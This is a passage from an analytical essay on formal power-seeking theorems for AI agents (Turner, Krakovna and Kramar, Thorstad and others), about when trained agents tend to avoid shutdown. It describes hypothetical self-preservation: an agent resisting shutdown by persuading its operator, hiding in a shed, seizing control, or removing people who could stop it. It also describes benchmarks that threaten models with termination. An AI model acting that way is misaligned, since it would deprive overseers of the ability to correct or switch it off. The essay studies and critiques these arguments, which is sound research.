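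How close to certainty p must be depends on the agents' goals, as the required discount rate did in the commit-or-wait example. If every agent's second choice is almost as good as its favourite, nearly all of them still prefer to rule one out at p = 0.99, though taking the control instead would leave them at most 0.005 worse off. Tarsney adds that agents have less incentive to seek power if their prospects are already very good or if gaining power requires giving up a lot. He expects his results to be much less informative about AI systems in a world of many competing agents, where none can expect to gain anything close to absolute power.

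### Survival, knowledge and other people

Gallow objects that some definitions make it a tautology that power is useful. He says that power is useful when getting it requires no sacrifice, but that the same is true of birthday candles. Tarsney answers that his results also show when agents will give something up for power. In the interiority row of the table, every agent would accept any risk below one in three of ending up with its worst outcome in order to choose freely among all three outcomes instead of facing an equal lottery over them.

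Tarsney and Gallow also disagree about survival. Tarsney assumes that a living agent could do nothing and so get the same lottery that its death would have brought. Survival then offers everything death does, and usually more. In Gallow's set-up, a world includes what Sia did, so the worlds that follow her death are not available to her while she lives. Two actions therefore never share an outcome, and only permuted inclusion can ever rank them. The argument over the chatbot's unread log also depended on whether goals can rate every difference between histories. Neither extreme is very plausible for survival. A goal could depend on whether the agent dies, but a goal about parcels or paperclips would depend mostly on the parcels or paperclips.

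Gallow suggests that Sia leaves more to chance if she enhances her own mind, since she can't foresee what she will choose afterwards. Tarsney argues that free information never removes a lottery from an agent's options, because the agent can ignore what it learns. In a simple example that supports Tarsney, an agent guesses the result of a coin toss and gets x if it is right and y if it is wrong. If it doesn't look at the coin, it has an even chance of each outcome. If it looks first, it can get whichever it prefers. Before looking, it can therefore predict the outcome even though it can't predict which guess it will make.

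The biases matter most for Bostrom's fear that a superintelligence would remove humanity as a threat. Gallow doubts that the biases support this fear, even if Sia's desires are random. Other deliberating agents tend to force decisions, so Sia might face fewer choices in a future without people. A plan to eliminate people would also depend on their responses, which are hard to predict, so it could leave more to chance even if the world afterwards were orderly. Even a real bias towards an act may not make that act likely. People asked for a number up to a billion favour round ones, but hardly anyone will say 500,000,000. Thorstad presents his own objections to the 2021 theorems as an extension of Gallow's argument.

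Gallow's point about forced decisions depends on counting choices, but an agent can have more choices without having more control. A besieged general, for example, makes more decisions than a victorious one. In Tarsney's terms, removing people would increase an agent's power only if they were preventing it from bringing about some lotteries. He also notes that agents need not compete for power. If friends ordering pizza would each accept anyone else's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, because one of them can then secure an outcome only if the others can't prevent it.

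## Trained agents instead of optimal ones

The agents discussed so far all act optimally, and Turner and colleagues left trained agents to future work. A trained system may overlook the best course of action or settle for an adequate one, and its goal may differ from the one its designers rewarded. Turner and Tadepalli show that many agents that don't choose optimally have the same statistical tendencies. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) narrows the set of goals to those that fit the agent's behaviour in training.

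### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli describe an agent by the probability p that it brings about an outcome from a given set. This probability depends on a parameter θ, which can be a utility function, the reward used in training or the position of a dial. A decision procedure is *retargetable* from a set of outcomes A to a set B if one fixed reshuffling φ turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B:

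$$p(A\mid\theta)>p(B\mid\theta)\;\Rightarrow\;p(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)<p(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta)$$

Suppose Pac-Man dies if a dial points to 1 and survives if it points to any number from 2 to 6. Swapping 1 with 2 turns the only fatal setting into a safe one, so this procedure is retargetable from death to survival, even though it involves no goal or planning. An agent that dies at every setting is not retargetable.

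By the same pairing as in the fork, at least as many reshufflings of θ then favour B as favour A, even if the agent doesn't pick the best option. If n different choices of φ work and their results never coincide, the reshufflings that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to one, as in the quantitative bounds for optimal agents.

For example, suppose Pac-Man can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple, and the utilities of these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Consider four ways of choosing:

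- An optimal agent picks the outcome with the highest utility.
- A minimising agent picks the outcome with the lowest.
- A *Boltzmann-rational* agent picks each outcome with a probability proportional to $e^{u/T}$, where u is its utility and T is a "temperature", here 1. Better outcomes are more likely but never certain.
- A *satisficing* agent picks at random among all outcomes with a utility of at least 3.

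The table gives Pac-Man's chance of survival. Each row covers two of the six possible orders, because the cherry and the apple can trade places.

| Utility of death | Utilities of the fruits | Optimal | Minimising | Boltzmann | Satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 and 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 and 0 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0 | 10 and 5 | 100% | 0% | almost 100% | 100% |

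The optimal, minimising and Boltzmann agents each favour survival in four of the six orders and death in the other two. The satisficing agent favours survival in only two and is evenly split in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli say that all four procedures strictly favour survival in two thirds of the orders, which is wrong for the satisficing agent. Their theorem still holds for it, because it never favours death.

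The same result has been proved for any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. This includes agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, and *quantilisers*, which pick at random from the top fraction of their options. In each case the set of options B must contain n copies of the set A, and swapping A with any of these copies must leave the complete set of options unchanged. The result therefore still requires an exact symmetry, even when the agent isn't optimal.

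It does make the tendency harder to interpret. Above a temperature of about 10.4, the Boltzmann agent favours survival in all six orders, because it chooses almost at random and two of the three outcomes involve survival. The tendency is therefore most uniform when the agent's goal has the least effect on its choices. As with the bandit that picks actions at random, a majority of orders favouring the larger set doesn't show that the agent values having more options.

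Even the agents that choose an outcome at random are competent at reaching it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man agent that picks a final screen at random will probably have to survive several levels to reach it, while one that presses keys at random will soon run into a ghost.

### Leaving the first room of Montezuma's Revenge

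Counting first actions in Montezuma's Revenge predicted a fatal move, while counting later outcomes predicted survival. In a larger example from the game, Turner and Tadepalli count later outcomes to predict whether the agent leaves the first room. The agent acts for 1,000 steps, and its reward depends on the last screen it sees.

Some final screens show other rooms or items found there, so they can appear only if the player has left the first room. Let n be the number of these screens divided by the number of all other reachable screens, rounded down. For an agent that always reaches the best screen, the reshufflings that favour leaving outnumber those that favour staying by at least n to one. Turner and Tadepalli don't calculate n, but they argue that it is large because each combination of rooms, scores and items gives a different screen. With a million screens that require leaving and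 a thousand that don't, the ratio would be at least 1,000 to one.

This result comes from the unequal numbers of reachable outcomes and doesn't require a move that closes off options. As in the reversible five-state world, the player can leave the room, return and wait there until the end. The result does depend on the horizon, because if the goal depended only on the screen after a single step, the player could not have left by then and no goal could favour leaving.

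The proof covers an agent that finds the best screen by searching through every possible sequence of moves. Nobody trains agents that way, so Turner and Tadepalli go on to discuss learning algorithms, with goals that give a fixed reward for each key, sword, torch or amulet the player holds at the end. Here they rely on assumptions about what the algorithms can learn:

| Algorithm | What they say about it | Basis |
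|---|---|---|
| DQN, an early deep-learning method for video games | cannot be retargeted away from the first room | they infer it from an earlier report that DQN scored zero |
| an imagined algorithm that can explore three more rooms | can be retargeted | they assume that it will fetch a sword if swords are worth more than keys |
| Go-Explore, a later method that solved the game | is even more retargetable | they judge that it is probably good enough at exploring |

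The example of the imagined algorithm shows less about reshuffling values than it seems to. The player can get a key in the first room, and can finish with both a key and a sword in the extra rooms. If every item has a positive value, having both is always better than having just the key, so an optimal agent would leave the first room under every such goal. No reshuffling is needed, because the goals all treat items as good, which amounts to building the usefulness of resources into them.

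The theorems about optimal agents take for granted that the agent can find every reachable outcome, but the contrast between DQN and Go-Explore illustrates that a trained agent can't pursue outcomes its training never discovered. Suppose one ending lies in front of a door and nine lie behind it, and the door opens only after the right sequence of ten presses on two buttons. With IID rewards and no ties, an optimal farsighted agent opens the door for 90% of reward functions. Suppose a learner instead tries random sequences and then goes to the best ending it knows how to reach. If opening the door once is enough to learn about all nine endings, the learner ends up behind the door for about 8% of reward functions after 100 attempts, 56% after 1,000 and 90% after 10,000.

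Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because a useful method must be able to train agents for many different tasks. In 2022 they said that agents did not show dangerous self-preservation because they could not yet learn such complicated sequences of actions. If they were right, its absence is less reassuring as agents become more capable. But to conclude that agents will usually learn to avoid shutdown, and not just that they can, we must still assume that rewards for outcomes that need survival are as likely as their reshuffled counterparts.

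### Goals that training leaves open

Training narrows the range of goals an agent could have. Training a robot to deliver parcels, for example, rules out every goal under which its deliveries would be mistakes. Krakovna and Kramar, researchers at DeepMind, therefore consider only the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains the reward functions under which the trained agent's choices in training were the best available. They assume that the agent learns one of these functions, and that each is equally likely.

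The agent then faces a new state where it can shut down or do something else. None of the states it can reach from there, including the shutdown state, came up in training. Swapping the rewards of two such states doesn't change how well any action did in training, so the new reward function belongs to the set whenever the old one does.

Their version of the swap uses states the agent can keep returning to. For each of these states, V is the expected discounted number of visits if the agent goes there and keeps coming back. At γ = 0.9, a state that the agent reaches in one step and then stays in has V = 10. The shutdown state, which I'll call *off*, counts for only one visit.

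1. Take a goal for which shutting down is best, and a state r with V greater than 1. Shutting down must be worth at least as much as going to r, so R(off) is at least V × R(r).
2. If rewards can't be negative, it follows that R(off) is greater than R(r), leaving aside the case where both are zero.
3. Exchange the two rewards. Going to r is now worth at least V × R(off), using the old reward of off, while shutting down is worth only the old R(r). Shutting down is no longer best.

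If n states have V greater than 1, then for each goal that favours shutdown, n different goals favour avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. As γ approaches 1, V grows without limit for every state the agent can keep returning to, so more states have V greater than 1.

The option-closing step is the move into the shutdown state. The proof depends on the agent being able to visit that state only once, while it can visit r repeatedly. If someone always switched the agent back on in the same situation, it could also shut down repeatedly, and the proof would fail.

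Applying the argument to the fork gives a result that Turner and colleagues' Proposition 6.9 couldn't. If the fork is new to the agent, four states (ℓ₁, ℓ₂, r₁ and r₂) have V above 1 at every discount rate between about 0.62 and 1. At γ = 0.9, V is 4.7 for ℓ₂ and 9 for the other three. Goals that favour avoiding shutdown therefore outnumber those that favour it by at least four to one, even though the agent has to pass through an entrance first.

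Much of this strength comes from a change in how the model counts reward. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent that shuts down goes on receiving the reward of the shutdown state forever. In Krakovna and Kramar's, it receives that reward once and nothing afterwards. To see the effect, suppose the agent can only shut down or stay forever in one other state, with uniform IID rewards and γ = 0.9:

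| Rewards lie between | Avoid shutdown, if its reward comes once | Avoid shutdown, if its reward comes at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 95% | 50% |
| −1 and 1 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 and 0 | 5% | 50% |

In the first row, no future is worse than receiving zero reward forever, so staying on is better under nearly all goals. In the last row, zero reward forever is the best possible future. A robot that receives a negative reward for every step it remains active has a good reason to stop. The assumption that rewards are never negative therefore matters, and whether it is appropriate depends on what a reward of zero means for the system.

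The theorem also assumes that everything after the choice is new to the agent, which rules out many cases. If developers include shutdown in training, the shutdown state is familiar and the theorem doesn't apply. The agent may still resist shutdown, but we can no longer treat the shutdown state's value as arbitrary in the count.

I find the assumption that all compatible goals are equally probable the hardest to accept. Krakovna and Kramar's example is CoinRun, a video game in which experimenters trained an agent with the coin always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. Pursuing the coin and pursuing the end of the level were both consistent with its training, which supports the idea of a set of compatible goals. But the agent's behaviour in training evidently carried over in an orderly way. If every arrangement of rewards over unfamiliar states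 were equally likely, the end of the level would have been no more attractive than any other new place.

A defender can reply that the theorem predicts only that the agent will avoid shutdown, not everything it will do in a new situation, and that this prediction could hold for orderly goals as well as arbitrary ones. For example, an agent that wants to reach the end of the level has to keep running. This is plausible, but it relies on a particular kind of goal and no longer on the count. Krakovna and Kramar present their assumptions as simplifications and ask for work on how likely they are to hold. Tarsney argues more generally that results with substantial assumptions about goals or environments can give only limited support to instrumental convergence in Bostrom's sense.

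### Reshuffled goals and actual agents

Thorstad uses Dreamland to criticize how the theorems count states, but he also objects to using reshuffled goals at all. In one of his examples, an agent in the fork assigns a reward of 3 to shutdown, 2 to each spot in the left room, 1 to each spot in the right room and 0 to everything else. This agent shuts down. Most reshufflings of its goal would have it do something else, but they don't influence the agent because it acts on its own goal.

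The size of the majority doesn't affect this objection. Thorstad's goal has 1,680 distinct reshufflings. In the long run, shutdown is the only best outcome in 321 of them, ties for best in 149, and is worse than some other outcome in the remaining 1,210. These numbers would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other goals, for example after slightly different training. Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems must interpret them as claiming this, and he denies that it is generally true.

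He compares the agent with himself. When an old lady wants to cross the street, he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make him rob her, but he doesn't think he was close to having such values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options raises the share of ways of reshuffling the values that favour a crime from one half to three quarters, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

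This is a strong reply to anyone who reads the share of reshufflings as a probability. It works less well against Krakovna and Kramar, who leave out goals that contradict training. Thorstad's values about robbery come from a lifetime of relevant experience, so exchanging them would contradict his training. The disagreement is then about situations the learner has never met. Thorstad expects a capable learner to extend its values sensibly to them, while Krakovna and Kramar assume that it might value them in any way.

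CoinRun is awkward for both positions because the agent extended what it had learned in an orderly way, but not as its designers wanted. Thorstad answers that such failures come from very simple systems and that language models understand human values much better. When he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving people tumours for research. This shows that the model could recognise an unacceptable plan when someone described it, but it is weaker evidence of how a model would act when pursuing its own plan, with nobody pointing out the unacceptable part.

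Despite this objection, the theorems are still useful as a warning about what designers can take for granted. If a designer knows only that an agent is capable and that its goal is some reshuffling of a given one, the designer has no reason to expect it to accept shutdown. Thorstad argues that designers usually know more than that, and any forecast has to use what they know.

### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering people

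Thorstad's other objection is about what the agent does if it stays on. The theorems are about avoiding a shutdown state, which he says matters mainly at a later stage of the argument for catastrophe. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't simply stop an agent that already had catastrophic aims, but not why it would have those aims.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. Thorstad considers two arguments for this. The first is that an agent might need resources to keep its options open and to stop people from closing them. But it doesn't follow that the agent would value its options enough to cause a catastrophe for people, and Gallow's doubts about whether eliminating people preserves options apply here too. The second is that the agents are seeking power by definition. But POWER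 is the ability to achieve goals, and an agent can want that ability in order to help humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

Suppose a robot can avoid being switched off by persuading its operator, by hiding in a shed or by seizing control of the country. All three keep it out of ∅, the shutdown state. A theorem that compares ∅ with everything else doesn't distinguish between them, and most goals might be satisfied from the shed. To predict that the robot would seize control, one would have to show that doing so makes possible outcomes that matter for those goals and that persuasion and hiding don't allow.

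Still, a robot that hides in a shed makes it harder for its operator to switch it off, and operators often rely on being able to do that if something else goes wrong. A tendency to avoid shutdown would therefore matter even if it never went further, and Thorstad accepts that it is an important part of the larger argument. His objection removes only the step from the result about shutdown to a catastrophe.

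### Reward and what a trained system wants

In May 2023, Turner himself added a critical note to his early forum post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He called the post beautiful, "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend). He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do, and expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they had first absorbed his later essay *Reward is not the optimization target*.

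The theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal, but in training, reward is a signal that a learning algorithm uses to adjust a network, making some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely. The trained network may not represent that signal, let alone try to maximise it. A dog that has learned to sit for biscuits may keep sitting when there are none. Knowing which policy would be optimal for the training reward therefore doesn't tell us what the network will do in situations training didn't cover.

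A reward function can describe a system's choices even if nothing inside the system computes it, but this doesn't help much with prediction. Any behaviour is optimal under a reward function that gives every state the same reward, so a suitable function exists whatever the system does. To predict what a system will do next, we need a reason to expect one function and not another before we see the behaviour.

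Turner and Tadepalli's approach offers a better reply, because θ can be the reward that the developer uses in training instead of the agent's goal. Retargetability then requires only that exchanging the rewards of two outcomes changes where the trained agent ends up, whatever happens inside the network. Turner says in his note that this later paper moved away from optimal policies and treated reward more realistically. In the paper, he and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would give a network different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities.

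Krakovna and Kramar also avoid the mistake of assuming that the agent wants the training reward, but they assume that it has learned some reward function under which its training behaviour was optimal. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how AI systems might treat human override, observes that this replaces one idealisation with another. It extends Turner's caution to their result and leaves open the empirical question of whether frontier systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

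So Turner's verdict is too harsh on the part of the theory about agents that actually choose between outcomes. If a trained system pursues goals about the world and plans how to reach them, the number of outcomes that require survival is relevant to what it will do. But Turner is right to object to using the early theorems to infer that training produces such a system.

### Testing the conditions in trained agents

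Experiments can vary some of these conditions directly. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) varies irreversibility in a set of environments for agents that must keep learning without a person to put them back at the start after a mistake. Its designers can make an environment less recoverable without changing its dynamics or the difficulty of the goal. They compare each version with a reversible one of identical geometry to see how far an agent's performance declines as mistakes become permanent.

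This isolates the effect of moves that close off options better than comparing different games could. But a drop in performance isn't evidence about power-seeking, because an agent may get stuck when it didn't know that a move was permanent. The theorems describe agents that know exactly what each move leads to.

*SysAdmin* (2026) studies power-seeking in frontier models and varies the threat of shutdown. In one condition, the model reads in its instructions that it will be terminated if fewer than 70% of tests pass by the end of its deployment, and it receives further warnings whenever the pass rate falls below 70%. In another, it reads that reviewers will check its approach for shortcuts. The threat without the reviewer notice is meant to isolate self-preservation.

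The comparison can show whether power-seeking depends on a threat to the model's survival. Interpreting a difference is harder, because the warning also indicates that the pass rate is very important. A model whose only goal is to pass the tests might react the same way as one whose goal is to survive.

A more direct test of the theorems would train many agents in one small world with reshuffled rewards and count where they end up. These counts could be compared with the shares for the commit-or-wait example, which show how often optimal agents wait as the number of endings behind "wait" grows. Repeating the training with only return moves added, or only the discount rate lowered, would show how closely trained agents follow the optimal shares under each change.
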